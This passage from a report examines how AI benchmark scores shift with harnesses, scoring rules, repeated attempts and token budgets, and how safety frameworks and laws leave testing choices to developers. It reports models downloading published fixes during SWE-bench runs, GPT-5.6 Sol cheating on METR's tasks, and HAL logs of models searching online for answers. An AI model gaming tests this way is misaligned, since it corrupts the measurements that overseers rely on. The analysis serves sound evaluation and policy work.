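| Problem runs | Whether a crash, a time-out or a broken rule counts as a failure or drops out |
| Reported figure | Average or best run, partial or full credit, one setting or several |

Some choices that look minor matter, such as whether models can reach the web during a test. In early tests for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), models had web access while they worked on SWE-bench problems, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access.

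The scoring rule can matter just as much. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran AI systems on 300 office and programming tasks, each with three to seven separately graded parts. With partial credit, the average score was 64.3 out of 100. In the same runs, the systems earned at least 80% of the credit on 48.8% of tasks and full credit on only 25.6%.

### One model in different harnesses

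On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of problems in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures second-hand from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor of coding tools. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness, so a 9.5-point gain would have moved the last of them to first place.

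Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined how much the harness affects scores on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had to work out which model and harness produced each entry, and only 61 of the 134 submissions had a single usable model name. Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 points. Within a single harness, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in nine harnesses, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems. The top thirty entries spanned only 8.8 points.

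These are associations, because teams chose their own models and harnesses, and a skilled team may have done well for other reasons. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, when many harnesses were early experiments. In five cases the same model and harness appeared more than once, and the results differed by a median of 5.4 points. One such combination solved 198, 277 and 314 problems on different dates. The harness had probably changed between submissions, so its name alone doesn't identify the method.

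Zhang and Xu's team also ran a controlled experiment with three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, testing each combination twice. The full harness could retry failed commands, shorten long conversations and check the model's work, while the minimal one had none of these features.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
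| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points, while the models in any one harness differed by only 2.5 to 5. The experiment shows that a minimal harness lowers models' scores. It is weaker evidence that the harness matters more than the model, because the researchers deliberately picked models that score similarly and harnesses that have very different features.

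They also report that a pair of models swapped order in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Six is the maximum possible with three models and three harnesses, but random orderings would average 4.5. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by one result in 200.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives firmer evidence on rankings. It analysed 29,923 attempts from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. For each benchmark, it estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the models would agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 for one that tests whether models can reproduce scientific results. The lowest estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), partly because most of the benchmarks had data from only two harnesses.

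Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. For models on their own, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by no more than 0.10, because extra tasks average out luck with particular problems but can't remove an advantage that comes from the harness.

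An AI test score is a dependable measure of a model in a particular harness, but often a poor guide to the model alone. The score is enough for a customer who will use the same model and harness, but not for someone comparing the capabilities of different companies' models.

### What happens when nothing changes

A model's score can also change when the tester runs it again in the same harness. Earlier research that Liu and Han cite found that scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many published differences between harnesses come from single runs, so part of each difference may be due to chance.

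Liu and Han used such reruns as their yardstick. They put seven models through three widely used harnesses, which were Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. Four of the models attempted a large set of 447 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with these pass rates (two figures mean two runs):

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 of the problems) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
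| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

No harness consistently scored highest. On the 45 hardest problems, which all seven models attempted, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of problems, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26%. Anthropic's harness gave Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 5.5, a lead of about 2 points on the larger set and none on the hardest problems.

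The DeepSeek row shows how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. The gap between the two was not significant when both runs were combined.

Liu and Han did find harness effects, but the effects varied by model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points, apparently because some replies hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems.

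Other studies have found similar effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks and found score gaps of 0 to 8 points, most too small to distinguish from chance. The amount of text processed per solved task varied far more, by up to 40 times. Yao and colleagues tested seven harnesses with ten models. On general tasks, with one run per task, the gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

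These results are consistent if most finished harnesses are about equally good, but one that lacks something a particular model needs can lower that model's score by tens of points. Liu and Han mention a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A developer therefore probably gains little by switching its own model between good harnesses, beyond the chance to keep a lucky result. It could gain more in a comparison by running a rival's model in a harness that doesn't suit it, and readers could not see this in a table that gives only model names.

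### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation uses it to test how well a model learns something new, and scores the model on how many moves it needs compared with people. The official harness is kept plain so that every company's model plays under the same conditions.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that that harness had lowered the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, leaving only a record of moves and short notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations (compaction). With retained reasoning and compaction both turned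 on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games with and without the "provider adapter", a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
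|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised at launch was the best of six adapter results, though the other five were close. The choice of harness made a much larger difference. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing $18,817 and the 62.7% run in the standard harness costing $26,098.

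Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9%, measured with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, measured in the standard harness. TNW points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, where Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

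Neither of Astra's scores is a mistake, because an ARC-AGI-3 score, like a car's official fuel use, is defined by the procedure used to measure it. ARC Prize says the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. It now plans to publish both results, clearly labelled.

OpenAI's case for the adapter is fairly strong, because the two settings match what its customers use and give no hints about the games. But the adapter preserves reasoning that the foundation can't read, and a score from it can't fairly be compared with a rival's score until the rival's model has been tested with its own adapter. With the adapter, the test also no longer separates strong settings from weak ones, since Astra scored near the maximum at every level of effort.

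### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating rule

Scoring rules can change a result even more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50%.

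In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. Cheating here means breaking the task's rules or exploiting loopholes. R&D World gives the results under three ways of counting those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
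| Leave out | about 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. METR said it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

Each way of scoring shortcuts has a defect. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting flaws in the test, and it puts the horizon at almost seven working weeks, far beyond the longest tasks METR used. Excluding those attempts removed the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable, and that is why the interval is so wide.

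Even the 11.3 hours depends on how well METR detects cheating, because any shortcut it missed counts as a success. METR at least had a usual rule before it saw these results, and it published the alternatives. A developer reporting its own test could choose the rule after seeing the results and publish only one number. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

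### Graders that measure something else

METR had trouble with a model that gamed its tasks, but a grader can also reward the wrong thing when no model is cheating. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which a model collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The grader relied on the submission's own account to judge whether it was complete and well documented, and never compared the records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648. Like the nitrogen test that failed to detect melamine, the grader measured a sign of quality that a bad submission could also show.

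The harness also masked differences between the models. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result for the model, so a simple script without an AI model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for Claude and Kimi. The researchers then made the models do this work and graded the records against the true ones. The scores of eight models that had been nearly indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 down to 0. Both changes were needed, because the better grader still measured the harness's work if the harness was unchanged, and the original grader still accepted wrong records when the models did the work.

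The same researchers found that τ-bench, which simulates customer service, has a stronger official grader that does check outcomes. But switching among the benchmark's four harnesses still shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 out of 1 and changed the models' ranking.

Software tests are stricter graders, but they can still make scores too low or too high. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite an audit that found quality problems in over a quarter of the tasks it examined, and removing the flawed tasks raised average SWE-bench Verified scores by 9.9%. In an earlier METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. A small study of one older model can't give a general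 rate, but it does show that code can pass the tests and still not be good enough for a person to accept.

Essays, medical advice and research reports may have no automatic test, so testers often use another AI model as the grader. OpenAI has published checks on two such graders. In *PaperBench* (2025), which asks models to reproduce research papers, the best model grader scored 0.83 out of 1 against expert judgements, on a measure that penalises both wrong passes and wrong failures. In *HealthBench* (2025), which covers medical conversations, the model grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. But the doctors often disagreed, so a different panel might have produced different scores.

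Using several model graders helps less than it might seem because, as with laboratory tests, averaging doesn't remove an error that the graders share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

Small changes to the prompt have less predictable effects than changes to the grader. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked two OpenAI models 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each version of the prompt. Polite wording and strict instructions about answer format each helped on some questions and hurt on others. The pass mark had a clearer effect. Whether a model was judged to know an answer depended heavily on whether it had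 to be right in 51, 90 or all 100 attempts.

A long prompt alone doesn't seem to raise coding scores much. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent about 800, yet Liu and Han found that their average pass rates differed by only 0.2 points. Larger gains come when a developer rewrites the prompt and the harness together. Zhang and Xu's team cite a case in which a new prompt, extra software around the model and a checking step raised one model's score from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Those two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the prompt.

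Allowing extra attempts is a more dependable way to raise a score. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in five tries 99% of the time, but all five times only 8% of the time. A benchmark that counts any success will give a much higher score than one that requires success on every try. The gap disappears if the model always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its size depends on how much the model's results vary between attempts.

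A tester who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds has to know the right answer, which a user usually doesn't. Developers can avoid this objection by having the system choose among its own attempts, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The model scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and 80.2% when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the software's visible tests and used a scoring model to pick from the rest. Anthropic published both figures and explained the method. The higher score is a real achievement, but it comes from a more expensive system, so a customer who pays for one attempt can learn very little from it.

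### Submitting many versions to a leaderboard

Besides selecting among attempts within a test, a developer can select among whole models. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by ratings it calculates from public votes. A visitor types a question, sees two anonymous answers and picks the better one. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names and see how they rated.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competed on the leaderboard. The team also submitted two identical copies of a small model, whose ratings differed by 17 points, enough to place other models between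 them.

By the earlier arithmetic, the best of 27 equally good versions will rate about two standard deviations above its true level. If chance moves ratings by a standard deviation of 5 points, that is a gain of about 10 points. The gain from real differences between versions can be much larger, because a developer can learn what voters like and build for it. Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place in April 2025. The public version was added later and ranked about 32nd.

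LMArena replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, so it wasn't unfair for one company to run more tests than another. It said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't try them. It also disputed the researchers' simulations and some of their data. It said that Meta had not followed LMArena's policy as expected with Llama 4, and it updated the policy.

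The reply is partly right. A company that makes several versions and releases the one people prefer helps its customers, and fresh votes after release should gradually remove the part of the rating that was luck. But not every company can produce 27 versions, even if all have the same right to submit them, and a reader who sees only the winner can't tell how many versions lost. The reply also doesn't cover cases where the company releases a different version from the one that earned the rating.

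## What AI rules leave developers free to choose

A company that enters 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard wants a high score, but it may prefer a low one when it tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, which typically set capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or a restricted release. Safeguards cost money and delay sales, so a result just below the threshold has commercial value, as a low mould count does for a cannabis grower.

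A developer can get a low result without falsifying anything. A model shows its full ability only if the tester works to bring it out with better prompts, tools, further training or a larger budget, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation hurts a developer on a benchmark it advertises, but on a test for dangerous abilities it may let the developer avoid an expensive safeguard. The report can still be truthful, like a "did not detect" from the old mercury method. Developers do have reasons to test thoroughly, since a dangerous ability they miss could hurt people and lead to legal action, but those consequences are uncertain and come later.

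### How much a bigger budget reveals

The best recent evidence on elicitation concerns hacking, and much of it comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, and until late 2025 this seemed harmless because models that hadn't solved a task early rarely solved it later. Then AISI and the security company Irregular ran models on private hacking tasks with limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones.

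AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, which would be about 5.4 in this example. If the developer had set its threshold at a 20% success rate, the model would stay below it in any test with a budget under about 14 million tokens.

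A token cap also distorts results by cutting off long tasks first, because they use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the leading models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest attacks presumably matter most for a threshold.

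A larger budget doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits for six models on five benchmarks outside hacking:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
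| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two coding benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits were already generous. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Defensive security work may also depend less on budget. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on hacking puzzles rose with spending, but on a test of investigating attacks the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models.

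Scores also depend on whether the model is told that its answer was wrong. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25.2 points if the models were told whether each answer was right and by 9.3 if they weren't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, so feedback is realistic in a hacking test. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks for an unclear result. A tester therefore has to choose the rule that suits the danger, and testing without feedback will usually give the lower score.

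McFadyen and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound on what a determined user could get, because their experiments used simple techniques and didn't try further training, for example. Older evidence also suggests that budget is not the only factor. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

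Cost is a weak reason to set a small token budget, at least for hacking tests. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the size of McFadyen and colleagues' suite, would cost about $3,600 per model. Harder tasks and more expensive models would raise the total, and laboratory studies of biological risks cost far more.

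### Whether outside testers find more

None of this shows that a developer chose a small budget on purpose, and there is very little published evidence comparing a developer's result with an outsider's on the same model and tasks. Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), these cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Some outside testers, including METR and Irregular, publish more themselves. AISI says that developers and testers also don't consistently report their limits on tokens, time or spending, so a reader often can't tell whether a poor result is due to a weak model or a short test.

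AISI's work is good evidence that ordinary tests understate hacking ability, because it shows that an outsider with a large budget can find abilities those tests miss. It is weaker evidence that any one developer's report understated a model's ability. Even AISI depends on the developer for access to the model. Anthropic gave it two versions of Mythos Preview, a model released in April 2026, and the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Testing only the earlier version would have missed this.

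Outside testers may also need the developer's permission to publish, as METR did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked whether the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference or suppression. All twelve scored zero, though a company may still allow this in practice without having promised it.

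### What the companies' frameworks promise

Most frameworks describe a dangerous ability but leave the company to decide later exactly how to measure it. The table paraphrases three leading developers' wording on cyber attacks, as set out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

| Framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
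| OpenAI, April 2025, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Anthropic said in an earlier policy that cyber abilities might need a threshold, but it had not settled on one. It dropped the category from the 2026 version but still tests for these abilities.

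No score on a named test determines whether a model meets any of these descriptions. A mercury limit of 12 ng/L leaves the discharger to choose a method, but it is clear what quantity must be measured. With these AI rules, the developer chooses the tests and then judges whether the results amount to "severe scale" or a "reasonably" defended target. Anterola and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind's threshold concerns harm while OpenAI's concerns ability, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

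Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median company got 18% and the best, Anthropic, 34%. Their marks for testing vary much more:

- On justifying that elicitation is thorough enough, OpenAI got 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero.
- On how often the company will test, Anthropic got 100% and Naver, a South Korean company, 90%. Seven companies got 10% or less.
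- On letting outsiders vet or help to design the tests, nobody got more than 25%.
- On letting outsiders repeat the tests, Anthropic got 50% and OpenAI 25%, and both kept the decision for themselves.

The scoring takes judgement, and it covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Counting only whether a commitment is present gives a more favourable result. Anterola and colleagues cite one such count by METR, which found requirements on how often to test in nine of twelve policies. The two results are consistent if many of those requirements are too loose to bind a company.

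The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for particular models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported some of their techniques, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reported none.

The three that did report chose different numbers of attempts. Anthropic gave results for five attempts at some virology questions, OpenAI for twelve attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind for 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, and the tester counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model would solve 23% of such tasks in five attempts, 46% in twelve and 92% in fifty. A reader who compared these percentages without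 the number of attempts would think they came from three very different models.

### What the laws require

The table covers the companies' frameworks and the main laws and codes that refer to them.

| Text | Does it name a test method? | Criteria for the test | What the developer discloses | Testing by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | No, each company chooses | The company's own | The framework, and as much about the tests as it likes | If the company agrees |
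| EU AI Act | Calls for "standardised protocols and tools" | State of the art | Documentation for the regulator | The European Commission may test the model |
| EU Code of Practice | No | At least state-of-the-art elicitation | Framework and reports to the regulator | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions |
| California's SB 53 | No | None | Public framework and summaries of results | Not required |
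| New York's RAISE Act | No | None | Public framework | Not required |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to prescribing a method. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. But the standards are still being drafted and no official European protocol for these tests seems to exist yet, so developers in 2026 have to meet the requirement without one.

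The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills the gap for now. Signing is voluntary. Developers that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although according to the Code, following it isn't conclusive evidence. Developers that don't sign have to show another adequate way of complying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

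Signatories choose their own risk levels and must justify them. For tests, the Code sets performance criteria in words. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, match what likely misusers could manage, and suit the model's expected use. The Code lists ways to do this, such as larger token budgets, better harnesses and further training. It exempts lighter checks run during development.

Unlike EPA's criteria for mercury methods, the Code's criteria on elicitation contain no numbers, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether 2 million tokens was enough. The regulator would have the better argument, because the Code requires elicitation to match likely misusers. At about $10 a run, an amateur criminal could afford 50 million tokens, so a developer would struggle to justify a much smaller budget for a hacking test by saying attackers couldn't afford more.

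The Code also requires independent outside evaluators. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on benchmark scores, and a model will look more like its safer predecessor if testing only weakly elicits its capabilities. The developer's choices in its own tests could therefore affect whether anyone else tests the model.

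The Commission can also run its own tests. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page on the Act, explains that its AI Office may evaluate models to check compliance or investigate risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July 2026. The Commission can ask for ordinary access to a model, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects against experts who favour the developer, but it could exclude some of the people who know these models best.

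This resembles the arrangement for medicines, except that a drug company knows the referee test in advance. The 2026 regulation's chapter on evaluations covers access and experts but doesn't name a method, so an AI developer can't know which test the Commission would use. Developers can't tune a model to an unknown test, and they have a reason to elicit their models' capabilities thoroughly themselves. They could also complain, as American factories did about the credible evidence rule, that they had no fair warning of how the regulator would judge them. The arrangement deters weak testing only if the Commission uses its power often enough for developers to expect it.

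American states regulate mainly by requiring publication. SB 53, in force in California since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law prescribes a test for whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

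California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that tests with 20 million tokens breaks a promise to use at least 50 million, but probably not a promise of "appropriate" testing. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and some commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

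Two other texts add checks by auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Their value here will depend on whether the auditor reruns the tests or only confirms that the company ran the tests it described. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

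### Why developers want to keep the choice, and what critics reply

The best argument for letting developers choose their test methods is that any method written into law would soon be out of date. AISI tested models' hacking ability with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and now finds that tests with this cap miss much of what recent models can do. If a law had fixed that cap in early 2025, developers could have cited it a year later as proof that they had tested properly. American dischargers could cite the 1974 mercury methods in much the same way.

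A single harness could also work badly with some models, a complaint OpenAI made about ARC-AGI-3. In a test for a dangerous ability, that mismatch would make a model look safer than it is. Some secrecy is also legitimate, because developers could train models on published test questions, and detailed questions about pathogens might help the people the test is meant to stop.

Official documents accept much of this. The EU Code calls finding the best methods "an evolving challenge" and welcomes alternatives that prove equally safe and more efficient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, said there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. Among critics, Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

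The critics' main concern, as Anterola and colleagues describe it, is that companies often rely on private internal tests, so outsiders can't verify whether a model has crossed a threshold or compare one company's threshold with another's. A company with weaker tests can then release sooner while claiming the same standard of safety, which puts pressure on its rivals to match it. This account of the incentives is plausible and consistent with the changes that Stelling and colleagues found, but showing that competition caused those changes would take evidence from inside the companies.

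Immature science is a good reason not to prescribe one procedure, but a much weaker reason to withhold the token budget, the number of attempts or the treatment of failed runs. Publishing these details would reveal no dangerous information and take almost no effort. Immature science also doesn't explain why five companies gave no justification for their elicitation while OpenAI gave a detailed one. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar position, "trust but verify", and recommended more disclosure and legal protection for outside evaluators.

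Critics who want a common threshold also have a measurement problem. Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' wording into expected harm. For cyber attacks, they had to rely on their own illustrative estimates of how many more attacks AI would cause and how often those attacks would succeed. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

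## Proposals for shared AI test methods, and objections to them

Results from companies' private tests of their models can't easily be compared, and no law yet names a method that would change this. Researchers, benchmark operators and standards bodies have suggested several ways to limit developers' discretion. Some proposals would prescribe the test itself, while others would let developers choose it but would require them to publish their set-up or would have someone else repeat the test.

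### One harness for every model

The most direct proposal, which works like a stack test, is to run every model in the same harness, on the same tasks and with the same grader, as ARC Prize does with its standard harness. A difference in scores then can't come from one company having written better software around its model.

The best-known academic version is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) built it because research teams kept writing their own test code and introducing bugs. HAL spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours. The team tried it on 9 models and 9 benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

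All of HAL's logs, 2.5 billion tokens in total, are also public. A shared harness shows that two models faced the same conditions, but only the logs show how each model got its answers. Some of them show a model searching online for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the task.

HAL standardises how runs are launched, recorded and priced, but the model's tools and prompts can still vary, and the team compared several such set-ups. A HAL score therefore describes a model together with its set-up. ARC Prize's standard harness also fixes what information the model can carry over between moves.

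### A fixed track beside an open one

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI computers. Companies submit the time their machines take to train a model to a set quality. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model by the same procedure, so the times can be used to compare the machines. In the open division, a company must use the same data and reach the same quality, but may change the model and the training method.

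MLPerf also makes it harder to benefit from luck. A submitter trains the model five times for image tasks and ten times for most others, drops the fastest and slowest runs, and averages the rest. Its rules forbid systems that detect the benchmark and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

The closed division works well partly because MLPerf isn't testing models. The organiser of a model test has to fix the harness instead of the model, and a harness can suit one model better than another. Even so, ARC Prize's plan to publish both standard and adapter results is a similar arrangement.

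Publishing both results doesn't stop people from comparing one company's open result with another's fixed one, as many reports did with GPT-6 Astra. A stricter rule would forbid advertising an open result without giving the fixed result next to it.

### Disclosure, or several harnesses

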